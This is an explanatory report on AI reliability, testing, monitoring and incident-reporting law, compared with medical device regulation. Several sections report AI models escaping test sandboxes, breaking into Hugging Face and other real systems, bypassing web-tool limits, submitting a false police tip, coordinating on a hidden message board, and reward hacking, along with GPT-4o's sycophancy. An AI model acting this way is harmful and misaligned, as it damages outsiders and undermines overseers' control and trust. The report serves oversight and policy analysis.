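Most published scores are averages, and a model with an excellent average can still be too unreliable for some uses. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on the questions, which came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try and reached 100 per cent when the scoring allowed for retries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent.

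Simple arithmetic explains most of a gap like this. If a model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, and its errors are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every answer is correct = pᵏ

If a model has a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in four attempts, and it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding in all four. Over 100 attempts, the chance that it succeeds every time falls to about 5 per cent. An AI agent that has to complete a long chain of steps without a serious mistake is closer to the case where every attempt must succeed, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

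Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8 per cent figure does not estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less there than with text, so a developer whose product never handles images could reasonably worry less.

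None of the questions tests safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and the developer can close an account after the first few. A person with a new account and a method that works is the greater danger, and an average over thousands of unsuccessful methods is little help in estimating that danger.

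### Tools and users that no test contains

A developer can test the model it is about to release, but not every product people will build with it. If a customer can connect the model to any or all of ten tools, there are 1,024 possible combinations, not counting differences in users, instructions and documents. Testers have to choose a few combinations and assume the model will behave similarly in the rest.

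The combination of circumstances missing from a test can be very specific, as one accident shows. In one of the security tests discussed below, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and Claude had an internet connection that the testers didn't know about. Either circumstance alone might have done no harm. A list of hazards drawn up in advance would probably have included a connection left open by mistake, but probably not the shared name.

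Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, in which case good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### A test that changed a release

The tests of Claude Mythos Preview strongly affected how Anthropic released it. In April 2026 the company announced that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Many were critical, and some had been there for decades.

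Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave technology and security companies access for defensive work. About 50 organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in their software. The aim was to repair these flaws before attackers with the same model could exploit them.

This was stronger evidence than most ability tests provide, because the flaws were in software that people use and an engineer could check each one. It was still evidence about ability, not harm. Nobody knows how many attacks would have followed an open release, or how many the head start prevented. A drawback of the restriction was that hospitals and small software companies outside the programme did not get the same help.

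The arrangement was meant to last only until Anthropic had better safeguards, and in June the company released Fable 5 to the public with filters on dangerous requests. Testing therefore led to a staged release. The decision was Anthropic's at first, but when it planned to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. By contrast, a device maker whose product the FDA restricts can look up the standard it has to meet.

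Astra differed in that OpenAI had decided before the tests what result would require stronger safeguards. Deciding in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a result it does not like, but OpenAI had written the threshold itself and could revise it.

### When the test itself does harm

Unlike a medical device on a laboratory bench, an AI model under test can hurt outsiders if the test connects it to the outside world, on purpose or by accident. This happened several times in 2026.

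The most serious cases involved cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal evaluations in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

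OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 of its own test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth case, from January, was in records the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

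Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour to both the model and the tests. Claude may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation, and it was willing to do damage to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so testing had revealed the faults but not what they would lead to. Cybersecurity tests also encourage this behaviour. They reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles, testers run them many thousands of times, and the usual safeguards are off.

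That October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder and more ordinary incidents. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a payment or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal.

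One such form was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip, which ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The harm was small, but such delays are familiar from the device record, and this one happened before anyone had considered whether the product was ready for the public.

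Patients in a device trial agree to take part, and an ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand, but the owners of the websites and servers in these incidents had not agreed to take part. That is a good reason to treat a test on the live internet more like a trial than a bench test, with a named person responsible for stopping it and a duty to tell those affected quickly.

### Pauses and containment

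Both companies paused some of their work to deal with the problem. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had added more protection. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outside testers must now use a sealed environment by default and check it before each test. They should have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for another way in. They also have to tell the model what is off limits. Anthropic recommends telling it "You should not access the internet" rather than saying there is no internet, which may turn out to be false.

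OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rules the company announced afterwards require automated monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

About a month later OpenAI had to stop again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had bypassed the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The August rules had not kept every model contained, although the escape seems to have been far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face.

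In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, use by staff and release to the public. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the damage also depends on how soon someone or something notices the problem before that order. OpenAI also requires a review, supported by a written safety argument, before staff can use a model and again before the public can. The separate review for staff use makes sense because a powerful model can do harm inside the company months before its release.

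These precautions make tests safer but also less realistic. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Released models browse the web for their users every day. Testers can build copies of websites, but a copy has no staff to deceive and few of the odd faults that Claude exploited on real systems. Some dangerous behaviour that a live test would have revealed may now appear only after release. For a model with strong hacking abilities and no safeguards, testing without internet access is still clearly the better choice. With a weaker model, a supervised test on a few real websites, with their owners' permission, might be worth the risk.

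### Inspecting the training

Developers and regulators can gather evidence before release by checking how a product was made, as well as by testing the finished product. The FDA, for example, also inspects the factory as part of premarket approval. The closest equivalent for a frontier model is to check how the developer trained it. Anthropic's account of the summer's incidents suggests such checks can find faults early.

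Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this in Mythos Preview, which had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add excessive disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including some that had loopholes and some that were broken.

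To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated situations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour. It does not prove that they caused the real incidents, although Anthropic suspects that they contributed.

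A regulator could ask for records of this kind, much as an FDA inspector asks for complaint files. The most useful records might be those of warnings that staff overruled. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training too long.

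## How well are released AI models monitored and corrected?

When a released AI model does harm, someone has to notice, and the developer has to hear about it, recognise a pattern and change the model. Device makers go through the same steps. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, as the models behind ChatGPT do, the last step can take a day, compared with about a year and a half for the average class I device recall. The earlier steps are harder to judge because developers publish little about how long they take, and American incident-reporting laws cover only extreme cases.

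### What a developer can see

Every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, which gives the developer a big advantage over a device maker in monitoring its product. DePuy could not watch its hip implants wear out inside patients, but an AI developer can usually log each user's requests and the model's answers. It also knows how many people use the model and how often. The FDA's MAUDE database lacks these figures for devices, which is one reason it can't be used to calculate rates of harm.

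Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so developers use automated classifiers. These are usually smaller models that scan conversations for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a weapon, and either block the answer at once or flag the conversation for review. Because dangerous conversations are rare, most flags can be false alarms even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A slower, more accurate check on the flagged conversations makes the work manageable, but it cannot find the five dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

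Users also complain through rating buttons, messages to the company and public posts, and security staff investigate accounts that seem to be working together. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. It banned accounts as it found them. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and had told Claude that the work was security testing for a legitimate company. Because investigators can compare many requests, they may notice a plan like this that a classifier examining one request at a time could easily miss.

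Much of the harm happens outside the conversation. If a man asks a chatbot about chest pain, gets bad advice and stays at home, nothing in the log shows that he was harmed. A hospital has to report it when a device kills a patient there, but a doctor who later treats the man has no duty to report the chatbot's advice, and may never ask whether he consulted one.

Developers see less when people use a model through another company's product. The developer receives the product's requests but may not know who the user is or what the product does with the answer, and complaints go to the other company. Some business customers have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their data. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer can't see how it is used.

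Surveys of health professionals give a rough idea of how many device problems go unreported. No comparable estimate exists for AI, although a developer could make one for harms that are visible in its logs. It could have experts identify the harmful answers in a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and then check how many of those answers its classifiers had already flagged. If the experts found 200 harmful answers and the classifiers had flagged 50 of them, the classifiers would be catching about a quarter.

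### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented correction of a released model followed an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of it. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI counts as sycophancy too.

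OpenAI trained the update by reinforcement learning, using several signals to reward qualities such as correctness and safety. It also added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

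The update then passed its tests before release. It did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and a small group of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

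A larger user trial would probably not have changed that decision. If people enjoy flattery, they will rate a flattering model higher, so ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Device trials that rely on a substitute measure have the same weakness.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early use and users' reactions, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday, The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

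OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault in its GPT-4o update and two more to remove it. Philips issued a recall eleven years after the first known complaint about its foam. But ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If a fifth of them used it on each of those five days, the total exposure was about 500 million person-days. The median class I recall of a heart device covers 7,649 units. Even if all of them stayed in use throughout an average recall, the exposure would be only about 4 million device-days, excluding use before the recall began. For most people, however, a day with a flattering chatbot is far less dangerous than a day with a faulty heart pump.

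ChatGPT's behavior was more dangerous for some users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many real users received answers like this or were harmed.

The fault was also unusually easy to spot. The model was plainly praising bad ideas, and many people said so in public. If an update had made the model slightly worse at noticing dangerous combinations of medicines, few users would have known enough to complain. Such a fault would be more like the exposed wires in the Riata heart leads, which most patients could not feel.

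Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from those the company wanted. The promised changes address that problem directly, but they were voluntary, and no regulator had to check that OpenAI made them.

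Users can resist a correction, as they later did with GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and objected so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Patients rarely campaign to keep a recalled device, but a model's users may like the behaviour its developer wants to remove.

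### A slower response in 2026

OpenAI responded less quickly when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. The attack came from an internal test rather than public use, but OpenAI was monitoring its own models on its own computers, which should have made trouble easier to notice.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The attack took place between June and July. About 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined in.

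Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs in May. It let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. Months later, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had taken over a German website. The escape in September also showed that the first correction was incomplete.

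The delay was months long, much shorter than Philips's. In both cases, though, the early evidence was in the company's own records, and the company decided who could see them.

### What developers have to report

California was the first US state to require incident reports from frontier developers. Its law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out in full. It covers four kinds of event:

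- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

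A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories but gives developers less time. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition.

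The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no number of days for these developers, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

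| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious incidents, including a single death |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
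| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Both states also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These deadlines are shorter than the 30 days device manufacturers usually have, but the American laws cover far fewer events. Device manufacturers have to report a single serious injury, and even some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report that its chatbot had talked one person into stopping a vital medicine, unless the case counted as a loss of control. OpenAI would not have had to report the GPT-4o update either.

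According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by limiting some of the categories to events that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, and the models make mistakes constantly. If developers had to report every error that could have led to harm, a state office might receive even more reports than the FDA, which has struggled to read the ones it gets.

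The current threshold, however, excluded the most serious known incident of the law's first year, the attack on Hugging Face. An official from California's emergency office said at a hearing in August 2026 that the attack had not met the threshold for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They wrote that three of the four categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was limited. They were uncertain about the fourth because it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only used every available means to finish their task, and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

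Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can answer such questions, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. They propose that developers report any event that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. To keep the work manageable, they suggest detailed reports only for the worst events and short ones for the rest, sometimes combined and sent at regular intervals. This would avoid the large volume of individual reports that the FDA receives, while still covering near misses, which a law limited to disasters leaves out.

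Even a legally required report may contain little. California asks for the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to. The EU code asks signatories for updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But lawyers at Latham & Watkins note that the code does not settle the criteria for when to report.

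After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 16 November, California sued the company under the state's law against unfair business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims yet. If they are true, the state got even this number through a special investigation, not through its reporting law.

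### Who can count the incidents?

The public does not know how many reports developers have filed in California, because the state keeps them confidential and exempts them from its public records law. Its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Reports in New York will also be confidential, and the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* schedules the first summary for 2028. The EU's AI Office must also protect the confidential information it receives.

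AI compares badly with medical devices on public access to reports. MAUDE is incomplete and often misleading, but anyone can search it. Everhart and colleagues used FDA data to find out how often manufacturers report late and which ones do it most. Nobody outside government could do the same with California's reports, and an annual total without company names will not make it possible.

Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit. But a regulator could publish the developer's name, the type of incident and the dates of discovery and reporting without revealing the flaw, or could delay publication until the developer has fixed it. The names and dates would be enough to identify developers that report late.

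For now, the public has to rely on databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, which draw mainly on news reports. They are useful for finding examples, but their counts depend on what journalists notice. One absurd answer from a chatbot may get dozens of articles, while bad medical advice given to a thousand people may get none. The number of entries can also rise because newspapers have become more interested in AI, just as reports about Philips's machines rose after the recall.

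California's SB 53 was meant to give the state better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the law trusts companies to manage risks while letting the government check what they say. It concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, the governor announced recommendations that include wider reporting, but they are not law (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

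### Changing a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can ban an account, adjust a filter or rewrite the system prompt within hours. Restoring an earlier version took OpenAI about a day. Retraining a model to remove a fault can take weeks, and the developer then has to test the result. Users do not have to install or return anything, or even know that there was a problem. Philips was still struggling to reach users nine months into its recall, so hosted AI does far better than devices at getting corrections to users.

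But a rollback works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. If every recent version can help someone attack a hospital's computers, going back one version does little good, and the developer has to rely on filters, which also block some legitimate work. A hurried repair can also introduce a new fault, as Philips's replacement foam did. For example, a filter written overnight to block dangerous medical answers could also block urgent advice.

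Corrections also don't always reach everyone. Developers often let business customers stay on a specific version of a model so that their products don't change without warning. This is sensible for a hospital that has tested that version, but the hospital keeps the version's faults until it moves to a new one. The developer can force the change by shutting down the old version, although this could break products that depend on it.

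AI companies, like device makers, normally decide when to act. The FDA can order a device recall, although it almost never does. California cannot order a model's shutdown, though the governor's recommendations would create that power for emergencies.

It is easier to check whether a fix has worked for a released AI model than for a medical device. After OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, anyone with an account could ask it the same questions again and compare the answers, whereas FDA staff often lack the time to check a device recall. Public testing is a good substitute for an official check when a fault shows up in a few questions, but it is much less useful for faults that are rare or appear only in long conversations.

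### Models that nobody can recall

None of these methods works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index of AI progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot can publish a better version, and websites can stop offering the old one, but neither step deletes the copies people already have. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and share the altered version.

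Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The precaution probably helped a little, but the model that Moonshot gave away was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent.

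The Riata leads are the closest comparison among devices, because doctors usually could not remove them safely either. But the leads could not be copied, and doctors knew many of the patients who had them and could keep checking those patients. The developer of an open-weight model does not know everyone who holds a copy and cannot examine how the copies are used.

How much this matters depends on the user. If a model gives unreliable medical advice, a responsible company that uses it in a product will want the repaired version and will install it after testing, so correction is slow but possible. Someone who uses the model to break into computers has every reason to keep the old version. The remaining defences against deliberate misuse are outside the model, such as repairing the software an attacker would target.

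Even companies that are willing to stop using a model may need a long time to replace it. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that American businesses were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and that removing the models later would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions, and their estimate of "years" is a prediction. A company that sends simple requests to a model may be able to replace it in days, but one that has trained the model on its own data and built several products around it would have much more to redo and retest. The prediction is therefore plausible for some companies.

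Businesses choose open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. A company that runs its own copy also knows that the model will not change unless it installs an update. By contrast, the GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days because OpenAI controlled the model.

Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after launching the model. Until then, it could still have withheld them if early use had revealed a serious problem. Twelve days was long enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but too short to find one that takes months of use to appear. Once the parameters were out, Moonshot could no longer recall the model.

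## When is it better to wait for evidence than to learn from use?

Moonshot could have held back the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro for longer than twelve days. It would have learned more about the model's faults, but businesses that wanted to run their own copies would have had to wait. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends largely on four quantities:

expected harm = chance of a flaw × harms per user per week × number of users × weeks until someone fixes it

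Suppose 100 million people use a new model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that seriously injures one user in 100,000 each week. The flaw would injure 1,000 people a week, so with a 10 per cent chance that it exists, the expected harm is 100 injuries for each week it would remain. The expected total is 100 injuries if the developer needs one week to fix the flaw and 10,000 if the fix takes 100 weeks. A test before release that catches half of such flaws would prevent an expected 50 injuries in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

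But people go without the model during testing. Suppose the model also prevents one serious injury per million users each week, perhaps by persuading people with dangerous symptoms to see a doctor. Each week of delay then results in 100 injuries that the model would have prevented.

| Weeks until a fix | Expected injuries without the test | Injuries the test prevents | Longest delay worth accepting |
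|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | Half a week |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 weeks |

The numbers are invented, but in general, the longer a flaw would stay in use, the longer it is worth waiting for a test that might catch it.

Because the quantities multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm. A developer that notices and fixes flaws twice as fast prevents as much harm as one that adds a test catching half of them, and its users don't have to wait. This is a good argument for releasing early and monitoring closely. Its weak point is that testers and users tend to miss the same subtle flaws, so the flaws that get past a test may take much longer than average to fix.

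Frequent updates can limit the harm from a flaw if the next version doesn't inherit it. In the example, if the developer replaces the model after 12 weeks, the expected harm can't exceed 1,200 injuries.

Regulators would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major risk-based framework for regulating AI gives a number. It proposes that an authority set a maximum probability of failure, and that developers show with a statistical test before release that their systems stay below it. It leaves open how to do this for general-purpose models. The maximum would have to depend on how many people use the system and how fast its developer can fix it. One injury per 100,000 users a week might be tolerable in a tool with 1,000 users, but not in one with 100 million, where it would mean 1,000 injuries a week.

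### What a limited release can reveal

A developer can release to a small group first, rather than to everyone or no one. If the flaw in the example exists, one million users would suffer about 10 injuries a week, and the chance of a week without any is about 1 in 22,000. One week with a million users would therefore almost certainly expose the flaw. Allowing for the chance that the flaw doesn't exist, the expected number of injuries would be one instead of 100.

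This assumes that someone connects the injuries with the model. If people report only one injury in ten, there is a 37 per cent chance of no report in the first week, but only a 2 per cent chance of none in four weeks. It can also be hard to tell these injuries from ones that would have happened anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients who received the drug. The investigators expected about 16 of them to have liver problems even without it, so they added a comparison group of similar size. A developer that counts heart attacks among its first million users needs a comparison group for the same reason.

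Much rarer harms would almost never show up in a limited release. If a flaw causes one disaster a week for every billion users, there would be one about every 19 years among a million users and about every ten weeks among 100 million.

According to the rule of three, if none of n users is harmed, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If each user has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people and warns against treating "no events" as proof of safety. In the painkiller study, even if none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

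If a million people use an AI model for a week without injury, the true rate could still be three injuries per million users a week, which would mean 300 a week among 100 million users. To rule out a rate above one per billion users a week, the developer would need three billion user-weeks without injury. That would take 30 weeks with 100 million users, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

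The calculation also assumes that the first users are like the later ones. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) write in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that volunteers for drug studies may be unusually health-conscious or unusually ill. The first people to try an AI model are probably more technical than the average user, and so better at spotting a wrong answer.

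For harmful answers, a developer can get more information out of a small test by asking the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still answer it one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability above pₙ, then for large n, approximately,

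log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b, where ψₙ = −log(−log pₙ)

They estimated a and b from the ten riskiest queries in a test, then extended the line to larger numbers of queries. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time.

That estimate is rough, but more useful than a report that nothing went wrong in 1,000 tries. However, the method worked only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and Jones and colleagues note that AI models in use answer billions a day. It also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that attackers do not change their approach when it fails.

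### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The expected-harm formula uses a fixed chance of a flaw, but a developer learns more about that chance with every test. Economists have modeled this learning to work out when a regulator should approve or withdraw a product, and how much the maker should pay for harm.

In the model in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Testing before release costs money but hurts nobody. Evidence arrives gradually and raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. An ideal regulator would abandon the product if this probability fell below one threshold and release it if the probability rose above a higher one. After release, the regulator would keep learning and would withdraw the product if the probability fell to a third threshold, between the other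 two.

A product therefore needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there. Suppose the threshold for release is an 80 per cent chance that the product is good, and the threshold for withdrawal is 40 per cent. A product with a 60 per cent chance should stay on sale if it has already been released. If it is still in testing, the maker should keep testing it, because that avoids the damage a bad product would do in the meantime.

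The maker's incentives differ from society's. In the model it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so without regulation it would skip the tests and never withdraw anything. Making it pay for all the harm solves the problem only if it also receives all the benefit. Suppose a good product is worth $100 million a year to society and a bad one costs society $200 million. A maker that bears the whole loss but keeps only $40 million of the gain will abandon testing too early, release too late and withdraw too soon.

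A smaller penalty, which makes the maker bear 40 per cent of the loss, leads it to withdraw the product at the right time. But the maker still pays the full cost of testing and gets only 40 per cent of the value of what it learns, so it tests too little and releases too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that official approval works better than liability when a product brings large benefits to people other than its maker. The regulator should then drop liability and set its standards for approval and withdrawal somewhat below the ideal, to keep makers willing to test. When those benefits are small, it should use the ideal standards and add some liability.

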